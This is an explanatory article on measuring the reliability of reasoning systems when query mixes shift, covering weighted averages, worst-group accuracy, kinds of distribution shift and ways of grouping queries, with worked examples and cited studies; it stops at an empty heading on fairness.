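# Worst-group scores, spread and average accuracy: measuring whether a reasoning system stays reliable when its queries change

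## Why an average score depends on the mix of queries

A reasoning system is a computer program that works out answers to questions, often by linking several facts or steps. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the best-known kind. Others follow links through a database of facts or search a collection of documents. Developers train most of these systems, which means automatically adjusting the program on many examples until its outputs improve. They then test each system on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and publish the share it gets right.

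A system's average score depends on how well it handles each kind of question and on how many questions of each kind the test contains. A system can score above 90% and still fail half the time on a rare kind. If that kind becomes common after release, users get worse results than the benchmark suggested, even though the system hasn't changed. Researchers therefore also report measures such as accuracy on the weakest kind of question (worst-group accuracy) and the spread of accuracy across kinds.

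A *query* is one input that the system must answer, such as a question, a maths problem or a search request, along with any documents that come with it. The *query distribution* is how often each kind of query occurs in a given setting. A *group* is a set of queries that share a stated property, such as needing two steps of reasoning. When every query belongs to exactly one group, the *mix* is the list of each group's share of the total, and these shares add up to one. *Average accuracy* is the share of all test queries that the system answers correctly. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the query distribution in training or testing and the one in actual use.

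### Systems A and B

Suppose that somebody gives the same 1,000 queries to two systems, A and B. The numbers are invented, and no real system produced them.

| Group | Queries | Share of test | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 600 | 60% | 98% | 93% | +5 |
| Two steps | 250 | 25% | 92% | 90% | +2 |
| Three steps | 100 | 10% | 80% | 86% | −6 |
| Irrelevant information | 50 | 5% | 50% | 78% | −28 |
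| All queries | 1,000 | 100% | 92.3% | 90.8% | +1.5 |

"Who directed *Jaws*?" takes one step. Asking for the birth year of the director of *Jaws* takes two, and asking who was president of the United States in that year takes three. The last group contains queries with irrelevant material, however many steps they need. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) describes a typical case, in which a trivial problem about owning a cat and a dog is padded with a sentence about the probability that the animals have certain weights.

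Real tests show this pattern, though not these figures. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), a test of school maths problems in Bangla, every model scored above 70% on problems of one or two steps and below 50% on problems of four or more. Adding two irrelevant details lowered accuracy by about 20% for the two models tested this way. Newer systems handle more steps before their accuracy falls. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six leading models on questions about a folder of financial documents. When the folder held only the relevant documents, all six scored 100% on questions that needed two linked look-ups. They scored between 55% and 86% on questions that needed five, though there were only seven of these.

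### The average as a weighted sum

A group's number of correct answers is its size multiplied by the accuracy on it. System A gets 588 one-step queries right, 230 two-step queries, 80 three-step queries and 25 with irrelevant information, which makes 923 out of 1,000. Dividing every group's size by 1,000 turns the sizes into shares, and the average becomes

average accuracy = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₖaₖ

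where s is a group's share, a is the accuracy on that group, and k is the number of groups. For the two systems:

A: 0.60 × 98 + 0.25 × 92 + 0.10 × 80 + 0.05 × 50 = 92.3

B: 0.60 × 93 + 0.25 × 90 + 0.10 × 86 + 0.05 × 78 = 90.8

The shares come from whoever assembled the test. Change them and the average changes, with the system exactly as it was. If each group made up a quarter of the queries, A would score 80.0% and B 86.75%, so a lead of 1.5 points for A would become a lead of almost 7 for B. (The plain mean of the group accuracies, which counts every group the same, is known as group-balanced accuracy.)

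B overtakes A on average score if queries with irrelevant information, the last group, grow from 5% of the test to more than about 9.8%, while the other three groups keep their proportions to one another. A leads by about 3.05 points on those three groups combined but trails by 28 on the last group. If the last group's share is s, the systems tie when 3.05 × (1 − s) = 28 × s, which gives s ≈ 0.098.

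The identity also implies that an average always lies between the lowest and the highest group accuracy, so no mix of these four groups can take A below 50% or B below 78%. When both systems are scored on the same mix, changing that mix can reverse their order only if each system leads in at least one group.

### How much the mix matters in practice

On a real leaderboard, the model with the higher average can still do worse on some kinds of question. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026) tests intuition about how neural networks train, using 500 questions with three options each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 76.0%. Opus 5 did better on questions about network design (61% against 58%), while Sol did better on questions about the training procedure (87% against 86%) and on questions that combined the two (85% against 81%). Design questions made up 34% of the test.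 On those rounded figures, raising that share to a little over 45% would put Opus 5 in front. Sol's lead is two questions out of 500, so it could also be due to chance.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) examined the effect on a larger scale, with 15 downloadable models and tens of thousands of questions from existing benchmarks, labelled by subject. The researchers drew test sets of 1,000 questions at random, evenly by subject, and in the subject proportions of each of two popular evaluations. Across these four types of test set, a model's accuracy varied by an average of 3.39 points in English and 4.95 points in Korean. The ranking of 29.5% of model pairs reversed between science questions and questions on art and sports. When the researchers assembled a test to suit a legal chatbot, the top two models swapped places, but the top model stayed the same when they assembled one for a guide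 to traditional Korean art.

Two benchmarks with similar labels can have different mixes of questions. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* found that humanities and social science supply more than half of the questions in MMLU, a widely used English test of general knowledge, whereas science and technical subjects supply 76.1% of its Korean counterpart. A model may therefore score lower on the Korean test because it is worse at Korean or because it is worse at science.

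The top-ranked model changes more easily when many models have similar scores near the top. *BenchScope* (2026) drew 10,000 random sets of weights for a leaderboard that combines six benchmarks. The leading model changed in 38% of the draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. That leaderboard ranks well over a thousand models, many of them presumably close together, so a small change in the weights can change the leader. Rankings were more stable in *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests whether models can judge how urgently a patient needs care. Giving its four levels of urgency equal weight lowered every model's accuracy, but no model moved by more than three places. Leaving out one of its sources of cases shifted individual scores by as much as 13.5 points. These results suggest that a new mix of queries can easily change a system's score, but can easily change the order of two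 systems mainly when their scores are close or their strengths are very different.

This matters because the mix of queries changes over time. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) tracks a sample of messages from personal ChatGPT accounts, excluding business accounts and its coding tool. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026), requests for help with writing fell in that series from 34.1% of messages in July 2024 to 21.4% in September 2026, while requests for information rose from 16.7% to 20.2%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* (2026) reports that coursework also fell from 19% to 12% of use on Claude.ai by February 2026, while personal requests grew from 35% to 42%.

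These shares are by topic and purpose, and a change of topic need not change how many steps a query takes. They are also estimates, so any average weighted by them is uncertain too. An earlier paper by OpenAI and Harvard researchers put information seeking at 24% of ChatGPT use in mid-2025, while the newer series gives 18.3% for June 2025. Search Engine Journal found no explanation for the gap.

### Three kinds of shift

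So far, only each group's share of the queries has changed. Kinds of queries that the test never contained can also appear, and the queries within a familiar group can change. Old group results are a good guide to the effect of new shares, but a poor guide to the effects of these other two changes.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of ten datasets for studying distribution shift, treats all data as a mixture of groups. Each group has a fixed distribution of examples, and a setting is defined by the weight each group receives. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same notation. A change in the existing groups' shares is a change in their weights, and a new group is one whose weight rises from zero. Koh and colleagues note that the distinction between these two cases can be unclear, since a group may be present in the old data but extremely rare.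 The scheme does not cover changes inside a group, because it holds each group's distribution fixed.

One way the mix can change is in the share of queries that each group makes up. For example, users of systems A and B might start pasting whole emails into their questions, raising the share of queries with irrelevant information from 5% to 20%. If the new queries in this group resemble the old ones, weighting each group's score by its new share gives averages of 85.6% for A and 88.8% for B. The same averages come from weighting each test query with irrelevant information by 4 (0.20 divided by 0.05) and every other test query by about 0.84 (0.80 divided by 0.95). *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) defines a score for deployment in this way, assuming that results within each group stay the same.

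After reweighting, 50 test queries determine a fifth of the score, so any bad luck in choosing them counts four times as much. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models as graders, lists two conditions for reweighting to work. The relation between inputs and correct labels must stay the same, and the old data must cover every kind of input that occurs in the new setting. A wrong forecast does not show which condition failed, or whether either did, because the estimated weights may also be wrong.

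The requirement of coverage fails when queries come from a group the test did not include. Suppose users begin to ask four-step questions, which were not in the test of A and B, and these reach 10% of queries while the rest keep their old mix. The known groups then contribute 0.9 × 92.3 = 83.1 points to A's average, and the new group adds between 0 and 10. A's average would therefore be between 83.1% and 93.1%, and B's, by the same reasoning, between 81.7% and 91.7%. B overtakes A only if it beats A by more than 13.5 points on four-step questions, and we cannot tell from the old results whether it does. Extending the trend from one, two and three steps would probably favor B, but that is a guess about an untested group. Although the test did not include four-step questions, a system may well have seen them in training and answer them perfectly.

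Changes inside a group are the easiest to miss, because every label and every group's share of the queries can stay the same. A question might still take three steps while the documents that hold its answer get longer and messier. After the clean condition, Sánchez tested this by giving the six models the same 41 questions with the full folder, so that irrelevant files surrounded the relevant ones. This kept the mix by number of look-ups the same, so reweighting the clean results would have predicted no change. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 85.2% to 67.5%, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell only from 82.9% to 78.9% and moved from joint last place to second. With so few questions the exact order means little, and Sánchez reports that several conclusions depend on how the grading program treats borderline answers, but all six models lost accuracy.

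A change inside a group can also help. *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (2026) reports that rewriting benchmark questions to make them clearer raised accuracy by 13 percentage points on average. Either way the old group accuracy has gone out of date, and only a fresh sample of queries from the group can replace it. (One could instead split the group, with clean folders in one and cluttered folders in the other, which turns the problem back into one of shares. How to choose groups is the next subject.)

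Outside experiments, the three kinds usually occur together. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used WildChat, a public collection of a million real requests to OpenAI's models. They fine-tuned three small language models on requests from one period, set of users or place, and tested them on requests from another. A language model then compared their answers with those of models trained on requests from the new setting. It judged the mismatched model's answer worse in 73% of comparisons on average, and in 88% when the settings differed in the type of user. These percentages measure how often the mismatched model gave the worse answer, not how far its accuracy fell. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading chatbot, but the results show that ordinary changes in who is asking, and when,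 are large enough to matter for small specialised systems.

Separating the causes of a drop in accuracy requires grading at least some queries from the new setting. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, show how to use such data to divide the drop among its causes. Their example is a model trained on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. It was right 70% of the time in West Virginia and 61% of the time in Maryland. The method compares the model's accuracy in the two states on the kinds of people common to both, and attributes any difference to a changed relation between people's characteristics and employment. It attributes the rest of the drop to Maryland having more people of familiar kinds that are hard to predict, or people of kinds that were rare in the West Virginia data.

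The comparison needs that common basis because otherwise the amount of the drop attributed to each change depends on which change is applied first. Suppose that A's weak group grows from 5% to 20% of queries and that A's accuracy on it falls from 50% to 40%. A's average drops by 8.7 points. The fall in accuracy accounts for 2.0 of those points if we apply the new shares first, but only 0.5 if we apply the fall in accuracy first.

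The remedies also differ. Cai and colleagues suggest reweighting the existing training data if familiar hard cases have become more common, and collecting examples of unfamiliar cases if those lowered the score. If the relation between queries and correct answers has changed, collecting more data like the old data may not help, and the developer may have to label new data or give the model information it lacked.

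## How queries are divided into groups

Group scores can predict the effect of a new mix of queries only if the groups separate queries a system handles well from those it handles badly. If every group has the same proportion of hard queries, the scores will be similar and won't show where the system is weak. Five common ways to group queries are by topic or user, by the correct answer combined with an irrelevant feature, by the number and arrangement of reasoning steps, by wording, and by using a program to find clusters of queries with many errors.

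### Topics and users

Queries are usually easiest to group by topic or by user, because benchmarks often come with subject headings and a company may know something about who sends each request. These groups are useful for studying changes in what people ask about or who is asking, such as the growth of personal requests on Claude.ai.

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier trained to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and tested on 22,281 images. The classifier's accuracy was 91% for patients aged up to 60 and 84% for older patients, but almost the same for men (88%) and women (87%). Accuracy can also hide differences in the type of error. The classifier was less accurate for Black patients (83%) than for White patients (87%), partly because it raised more false alarms for Black patients,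 yet it detected 60% of the enlarged hearts among Black patients and only 43% among White patients.

A label of this kind may stand in for something else. Earlier work cited by Bissoto and colleagues traces many differences in X-ray classifiers' performance between the sexes to tubes and other support devices. If a hospital starts using more of these devices, accuracy can change even if the shares of men and women stay the same. Topic labels have a similar weakness because they are a poor guide to difficulty. "Who directed *Jaws*?" and the harder question "Who was president in the year the director of *Jaws* was born?" could both be labeled "film".

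### Answers combined with irrelevant features

A system sometimes learns to rely on a feature that tends to occur with the correct answer but has no bearing on it. Researchers call this a spurious correlation. To find it, they divide queries into groups, one for each combination of a possible answer and the presence or absence of the feature.

Suppose that half the X-rays in a test show a disease, and that a hospital's tag appears on 80% of the diseased images but only 20% of the healthy ones. A classifier that answers "diseased" whenever it sees the tag and "healthy" otherwise is right 80% of the time. Its accuracy is also 80% on diseased images, healthy images, images with the tag and images without it. The problem appears only when the images are divided into four groups by both disease and tag. The classifier gets every diseased image with a tag and every healthy image without one right,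 and all the others wrong. If the tag becomes equally common on diseased and healthy images, its accuracy falls to 50%.

Bissoto and colleagues added two artificial marks to real X-rays, a hospital tag and a set of bright vertical lines. Each mark appeared on 80% of the diseased training images and 20% of the healthy ones. When they grouped the results by the lines alone, as if nobody had recorded the tag, they missed much larger gaps that the tag had caused.

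These groups can therefore show what happens when a spurious correlation weakens or reverses, but only for features that someone has recorded. They also need a short list of possible answers, so they work for yes-or-no questions but not for questions such as "Who directed *Jaws*?", which have thousands of possible answers. The number of groups also grows quickly as features are added. Ten yes-or-no features and two possible answers make 2,048 groups, more than the number of queries in the test of systems A and B.

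### Steps and structure

Grouping queries by the number of steps shows what may happen when users start to ask longer questions. However, a system can sometimes answer a question without working out every step. Gregucci, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?*, found that this undermined the standard tests of question answering over knowledge graphs.

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a link from a film to the city where it was shot. Answering a multi-step query means following several links. To find actors who appeared in a film shot in New York and released on Blu-ray, a system can list the films linked to New York, list the films linked to Blu-ray, keep those on both lists, and follow a link from each film to its actors. Researchers label this structure "2i1p", for an intersection of two links followed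 by a path of one link.

A missing link is a true fact that the graph lacks. *CQD-SHAP* (Abbasi and Heindorf, 2025) notes that only 25% of the more than 3 million people in Freebase, a large knowledge graph, have a recorded nationality. Models predict such links from patterns in the rest of the graph. To test the models, researchers hide some known links and ask questions whose answers depend on at least one hidden link.

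Answers to the same question can differ greatly in difficulty. In an example from Gregucci and colleagues, a model can reach Kirsten Dunst through *Spider-Man 2* by predicting one link, because the graph already contains the other two. To reach Andy Serkis through *King Kong*, it must predict all three. They call the first case partial inference and the second full inference. If several routes lead to the same answer, they classify the answer by the route with the fewest missing links.

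In FB15k237, a widely used test based on Freebase, 96.7% of the 2i1p question–answer pairs require a model to predict just one link, and only 0.1% require full inference. A group called "complex" therefore mostly tests an easy task.

How many links an answer lacks depends largely on how the researchers hid links when they built the test. If they hide 5% of links at random and each answer needs three, then among answers with at least one hidden link, about 95% lack exactly one and about 0.09% lack all three (0.05³ divided by 1 − 0.95³).

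Gregucci and colleagues then scored existing models separately at each level of difficulty. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a correct answer 100 points if the model ranks it first, 50 if second and 10 if tenth. The table shows four of the models on 2i1p questions.

| Links the model must predict | Share of pairs | QTO | CLMPT | CQD | CQD-Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 96.7% | 25.3 | 19.1 | 21.0 | 24.6 |
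| Two in a chain | 1.8% | 10.3 | 18.7 | 10.5 | 10.0 |
| Two that meet at one film | 1.4% | 8.6 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| All three | 0.1% | 8.1 | 13.2 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| All pairs | 100% | 24.7 | 19.3 | 20.7 | 24.0 |

(The bottom row isn't an exact weighted average of the others, because the test averages over each question's answers before it averages over questions.)

QTO has the best overall score, but CLMPT does better when all three links are missing. In five of seven multi-step structures in FB15k237, the model with the best overall score is not the best on full inference. Some of these reversals could be due to chance, since full-inference pairs are so rare.

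Comparing CQD with CQD-Hybrid gives clearer evidence that a system can greatly raise its overall score on a test of "complex" reasoning just by looking up known facts. Gregucci and colleagues made CQD-Hybrid by changing CQD only to give the highest possible score to every link already in the training graph. This raised the overall score from 20.7 to 24.0 but did not improve full inference.

They also built new versions of the tests, with equal numbers of pairs at each level of difficulty. For chains of three links, for example, they drew 10,000 pairs requiring one prediction, 10,000 requiring two and 10,000 requiring three. Scores fell sharply. QTO's score dropped from 54.6 to 10.1 on questions with three conditions that must all hold. QTO had led on most structures in the old tests, but no model did in the new ones.

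The new mix explains only part of QTO's drop. In the old test, QTO scored 56.4, 15.4 and 5.4 on pairs with one, two and three missing links, a plain mean of 25.7. In the new test it scored 40.0, 6.5 and 8.2, a mean of 18.2, so pairs with one or two missing links also became harder. This may be because the new tests limit how often the same starting point can appear to 20%, while the United States was a starting point in 30.1% of these questions in the old test. The reported score of 10.1 is lower than that 18.2 mean, presumably because the test averages by question and not by pair.

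Scores also depend on how researchers hide links. Gregucci and colleagues built a third test from a graph of political events, in which models train on the earliest 80% of links and must predict later ones. On questions with a single link, QTO scored 16.6 on this test and 46.7 on the Freebase test. The two graphs differ in other ways, but predicting future events is probably harder than filling random gaps.

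Even in a balanced test, the hard groups may not measure reasoning. *Counting Still Counts* (Brunink, Daza and colleagues, 2025) compares five models with query relaxation, a simple method that needs no training, on the new tests. Suppose somebody asks where Aaron Judge's baseball team is located, and the graph contains neither his team nor its location. The method drops his name, looks for the locations of all players' teams, and ranks places by the number of paths that lead to them. In the paper's illustration, the United States and Canada tie with five paths each, and the United States ranks first because the graph places more things there.

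On chains of three links in the Freebase test, relaxation scored 3.9, and the five models scored between 2.4 and 4.0. On questions with three simultaneous conditions, the models scored between 7.2 and 12.8, and relaxation scored 5.2. Brunink and colleagues conclude that neural models do not consistently beat relaxation. That is true of the weaker models, but QTO beat relaxation in 20 of the 21 combinations of test and structure.

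On the more complex structures, the top answers from relaxation and from the models had little overlap, so their similar scores don't mean that the models were merely counting. When Brunink and colleagues took the better of QTO's and relaxation's rankings for each question, the score on three-link chains rose from 3.8 to 5.6. This is an upper limit, since choosing the better ranking requires knowing the correct answer. Still, trying a method that skips most of the steps is a useful check on any group that is supposed to need several.

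### Wording and overlapping groups

Grouping queries by wording can show how well a system performs when people phrase the same requests differently, for example when they move from short searches to conversation. This grouping does not measure changes in what people want to know. The results can also be misleading if the questions differ between groups along with the wording.

*EduExplain* (Ahmed, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tests how well search systems choose textbook material to explain a science topic. The benchmark has 321 queries, each with up to three accepted sets of passages, figures, examples or activities. A score from 0 to 1 measures how closely a system's selection matches those sets. Each query has three versions, a short search, a chat message and a fuller question, but the main tests used only one version of each query, chosen at random. The score was 0.387 for the fuller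 questions, 0.349 for the searches and 0.348 for the chat messages. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the three groups contained different queries, so the gap may not be due to wording. Testing every version of each query, an approach covered later under consistency, would remove that doubt.

This problem is called confounding. Two groupings overlap, so a difference due to one appears in the other. *EduExplain* has another example. Queries about one concept scored 0.379, those about two scored 0.269 and those about three scored 0.385. Two concepts are unlikely to be harder to explain than three. Ahmed and colleagues found that 33% of the two-concept queries asked for a visual explanation or contained a misconception, compared with 11% of one-concept and 14% of three-concept queries. Misconceptions were the lowest-scoring category, at 0.246. A query such as "Do plants get food from the soil?"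 shares few words with the material that corrects it.

They attribute the low two-concept score to this concentration of harder categories, but it seems to explain only part of the difference. In their results, visual and misconception queries together average about 0.30, and the other categories about 0.37. Raising the share of harder queries by 22 percentage points should therefore lower a group's score by about 0.02, but two-concept queries score 0.11 below one-concept queries. There are only 57 two-concept queries, so chance may account for some of the rest. Comparing one-concept and two-concept queries within the same category would better show whether the number of concepts itself affects the score.

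Differences in grading can also distort a comparison. The benchmark's main score uses whichever accepted set best matches the system's selection, which favours queries with several accepted sets. Every revision-summary query has three accepted sets, while most visual-explanation queries have one. Revision queries scored 0.454 on this measure and visual queries 0.348. When Ahmed and colleagues averaged over all accepted sets instead, the scores were almost equal, at 0.335 and 0.339.

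The groups for systems A and B overlap in the same way, because queries with irrelevant information can need any number of steps. Suppose all 50 of these queries need three steps. Based on the ordinary three-step queries, we would expect A to score 80% and B 86%. A scores 50%, so the irrelevant information probably lowers its score by about 30 points. B scores 78%, only four correct answers fewer than expected, so the number of steps could explain most of its difficulty with this group.

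A crossed design separates the two effects by testing every combination of two features on the same problems. For A and B, this would mean writing each query both with and without irrelevant information. *GRAIN* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a design in GRIT, a test of problems about networks, such as finding the shortest route between two places. Each problem is written both as a plain description and as a realistic story, and each of these uses four ways of naming the points in the network. A program fills in fixed templates, so the network is the same in all eight versions. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on shortest-route problems.

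| Form | Standard labels | Random numbers | Meaningful names | Mixed names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 83.3% | 66.7% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Realistic story | 71.7% | 76.7% | 68.3% | 65.0% |

Replacing standard labels with random numbers lowered accuracy by almost 17 points in the plain descriptions but raised it by 5 points in the stories. If we grouped the results by naming alone, accuracy would fall from 77.5% to 71.7%, and we might conclude that random numbers always lower it. The percentages suggest about 60 questions in each cell, so the 5-point rise is only three questions and may be chance. A stronger model, DeepSeek-3.2 in its reasoning mode, scored between 86% and 97% in all eight versions.

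Grouping queries by combinations of two features does not measure the effect of a third. Yuan and colleagues also trained their own model, GRAIN, on many combinations of names and stories. It scored 95.8% on the main test but 88.0% on a test with story settings and names that were not in its training data.

### Groups that a program discovers

All the groups so far require someone to choose a property in advance. Automatic discovery can find weaknesses that nobody thought to label, and so warn of shifts that the existing labels would miss. Bissoto and colleagues tested their X-ray classifier this way, using CLIP, a general-purpose image model, to turn each X-ray into a list of numbers, so that similar images had similar numbers. They added the classifier's prediction for each image, then used a clustering program to sort the images into 15 groups. The same approach can work for text, using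 numbers from a language model.

Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the discovered groups, but only from 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded information such as age, sex and other medical conditions. In the weakest discovered group, the classifier answered "enlarged heart" for almost every image. Since the clustering program used the classifier's predictions, it may have just grouped the positive predictions together. In that case, we can infer from the 61% that positive predictions are often wrong, but not which patients are at risk. Another weak group, with an accuracy of 76%, was more informative because many of its images showed pacemakers.

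Groups discovered by clustering need to be checked on new data, because among many clusters, some will have a lot of errors by chance. If we split system B's 1,000 queries at random into 20 groups of 50, the worst group would typically score about 82%, even though B scores 90.8% overall. Bissoto and colleagues therefore formed their clusters on one set of images and measured accuracy on another, correcting for the number of comparisons. On the new images, 11 of the 15 groups still differed significantly in accuracy from the rest.

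That check shows that the differences persist in new images from the same dataset, but not that they would appear at another hospital or that these are the only sensible groups. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced CLIP with a model trained on biomedical images and text, four of the 15 groups were linked to lung disease, whereas none had been before. Both versions produced a group of mostly positive predictions and another with many pacemakers, which makes those two findings more convincing.

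The recorded information could not explain some of the groups. The clustering program can assign each new X-ray to a group, so a hospital could still monitor these groups and send images from the weak ones to a specialist. But without knowing what the images in a weak group share, hospital staff could not predict which changes in patients or equipment would make that group more common.

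## What the worst-group score measures and guarantees

Worst-group accuracy is a system's accuracy on the group it handles worst. If a₁, a₂, …, aₖ are its accuracies on k groups, its worst-group accuracy is

m = min(a₁, a₂, …, aₖ)

System A's worst-group score is 50%, the lowest of 98%, 92%, 80% and 50%. System B's is 78%. Both systems do worst on queries with irrelevant information, but the worst group can differ between systems.

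### Why no mix can score lower

A system's average weights its group accuracies by shares that are never negative and add up to one. Every accuracy is at least m, so replacing each of them with m cannot raise the total:

s₁a₁ + … + sₖaₖ ≥ s₁m + … + sₖm = (s₁ + … + sₖ)m = m

When every query comes from the worst group, the average accuracy equals the worst-group accuracy, m. This is the lowest average that any mix of groups can produce.

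Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) get the same result from geometry in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. With three groups, the possible mixes form a triangle, and each corner contains only one group. The average changes at a constant rate along any straight line across the triangle, so it reaches its lowest value at a corner.

The average can be much higher than the worst-group score. Sagawa and colleagues trained a classifier in the usual way to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs, some with water in the background and some with land. It scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

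The result concerns true group accuracies. B's 78% comes from only 50 queries, so its real floor could be higher or lower. (The lowest of several noisy scores also tends to come out too low, a problem that belongs with sampling error.)

To use the score as a guarantee about a system after release, one has to accept three premises:

1. Every future query belongs to one of the tested groups.
2. The queries within each group stay the same, and so does the system.
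3. Any mix of the groups may occur.

The floor fails if either of the first two is false. If only the third is false, the floor still holds, but it may be far below any average that users will see.

### Queries outside the known groups

If a share u of future queries comes from untested groups, the system might get all of them wrong, so the floor drops from m to (1 − u) × m. If four-step questions make up 10% of queries, B's floor falls from 78% to 70.2% and A's from 50% to 45%.

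Some groups have no training examples. Yang and colleagues call the ability to handle them attribute generalisation, and one of their image datasets has such groups. If the test includes one, its score counts towards the minimum like any other group's.

A weak group can also go unnoticed inside a tested one. Suppose 40 of the 50 queries with irrelevant information contain one stray sentence, and the other 10 contain a long stray passage. If B gets 36 of the 40 right but only 3 of the 10, it scores 39 out of 50, or 78%. If users then send only queries with long passages, its accuracy falls to 30%, far below the supposed floor. Splitting a group can never raise the worst-group score, because the group's accuracy is an average over its parts, so at least one part must score as low as the group or lower.

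*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often learn which groups matter only after a system's release. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the medically important groups of patients changed with new variants, vaccination and earlier infections.

They also tested what happens when developers know only some of the groups. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, they tuned several training methods for the best worst-group accuracy across races, then tested the resulting classifiers on combinations of race and gender. One method, which retrains only the last stage of a classifier, scored 71.1% on its worst combination, compared with 74.0% when they could use all the combinations for tuning. The standard deviation over three runs rose from 0.2 to 6.9 points, so the drop could be chance, but the results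 clearly became less dependable.

Gourabathina and colleagues prove that there is always at least one group whose omission can defeat the purpose of training for the worst group. Either ordinary training already does as well as worst-group training on the worst of the remaining groups, or some model that is best for those groups does worse than ordinary training on the omitted one. They don't claim that every omitted group does worse.

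### Changes inside a group

Research on worst-group accuracy usually holds the examples inside each group fixed. WILDS does this, as does *ProME* (2026), a paper on training classifiers without group labels. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) object in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* that old data often represent a group poorly when the data are noisy or conditions change.

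In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) measured how much such a change can matter. In one test, a classifier had to tell blond hair from other hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The usual four groups combine hair colour and gender. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

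Jo and colleagues rearranged the photographs so that blond men never wore glasses in the training set and always wore them in the test set. They then trained models using four existing methods that aim for high worst-group accuracy and one of their own.

| Method | Worst group, original | Worst group, rearranged | Average, original | Average, rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDE | 91.0% | 56.3% | 92.0% | 91.6% |
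| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| LISA | 89.3% | 60.6% | 92.4% | 92.1% |
| DFR | 80.7% | 50.3% | 90.6% | 90.5% |
| New method | 90.4% | 72.1% | 92.7% | 91.3% |

PDE, which begins training on a small balanced set and gradually adds the rest, had the highest worst-group accuracy on the original data, and that accuracy also fell the most. It fell by about 34.7 percentage points, which is 38% of the original score, though the paper writes the drop as 34.7%. Average accuracy hardly changed, because it weights each group by its share of the training data and blond men make up less than 1% of that data.

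These figures probably overstate how far an existing system's score would fall. Jo and colleagues took the older methods' original CelebA scores from earlier papers but ran the rearranged test themselves, so differences in set-up may explain part of the drop. Their own method, which they ran on both versions, lost 18.3 points. PDE's new score also had a standard deviation of 11.2 points over three runs. The models trained on no images of blond men with glasses, so the drop reflects poorer training data as well as a changed test. A system trained on a few such images would probably lose less.

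The same researchers found a much smaller effect with the bird photographs. They put only waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes, in the training images of waterbirds on land, and only seabirds, such as gulls and puffins, in the test images. With correct labels in both the original and rearranged datasets, the worst-group score of Group DRO, the training method that Sagawa and colleagues studied, fell from 94.1% to 91.7%, and the new method's score fell from 95.1% to 93.7%. Without that correction, Group DRO's score seemed to rise from 90.6% to 91.7%, because the original dataset wrongly labels three land species as waterbirds (the western wood-pewee, the eastern towhee and the western meadowlark) and the rearranged version does not.

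So a change inside a group can lower a method's score by anywhere from a couple of points to about 35. If we can estimate the largest likely loss dᵢ for each group, the floor becomes the lowest value of aᵢ − dᵢ. Suppose B could lose 10 points on queries with irrelevant information and 20 on three-step questions. Its scores could then fall to 68% (78 − 10) and 66% (86 − 20), so its floor would be 66% and three-step questions would replace irrelevant information as the worst group. Jo and colleagues use a similar allowance in training. They make it proportional to 1/√n for a group of n examples, so that it is larger for small groups, because a small sample represents its group less reliably.

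The group scores also apply only to the version of the system that was tested, so the developer needs to run the test again after each update.

### Whether the worst mix is realistic

A's 50% applies only if queries with irrelevant information grow from 5% of the total to all of it, which is very unlikely for a service with many kinds of users. Sagawa and colleagues warn that preparing for too wide a range of settings produces overly pessimistic models, which guard against implausible cases. They therefore consider only mixes of a few carefully chosen groups, but these still include mixes made up of a single group. In the bird test, waterbirds on land made up 56 of the 4,795 training images, yet one such mix contains nothing else, so the answer would always be "waterbird" and nobody would need a classifier.

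One could instead limit how far the mix may move. Jo and colleagues include such a limit in their general formula, but they leave it out of their experiments because researchers in this area usually assume that nobody can forecast the shares. A company that knows its users may be able to. Suppose it is confident that queries with irrelevant information will never exceed 20%. The worst remaining mix has 20% of these queries and 80% from the next weakest group, three-step questions:

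A: 0.20 × 50 + 0.80 × 80 = 74.0

B: 0.20 × 78 + 0.80 × 86 = 84.4

B's lead shrinks from 28 points to 10.4. The softer measures in the next section also avoid putting all the weight on one group.

A single customer is more likely than a whole service to send queries mostly from one group. A law firm that pastes entire email threads into every question may send almost nothing but queries with irrelevant information, even if these are 5% of the service's total. When the groups are groups of people, the mix hardly matters, because somebody who writes in a minority dialect always gets the accuracy for that dialect, however few others use it. The worst-group score is therefore sensible to plan around when groups correspond to customers or people, but it is usually too pessimistic as a forecast of a service's overall accuracy.

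### Fairness and the gap between groups

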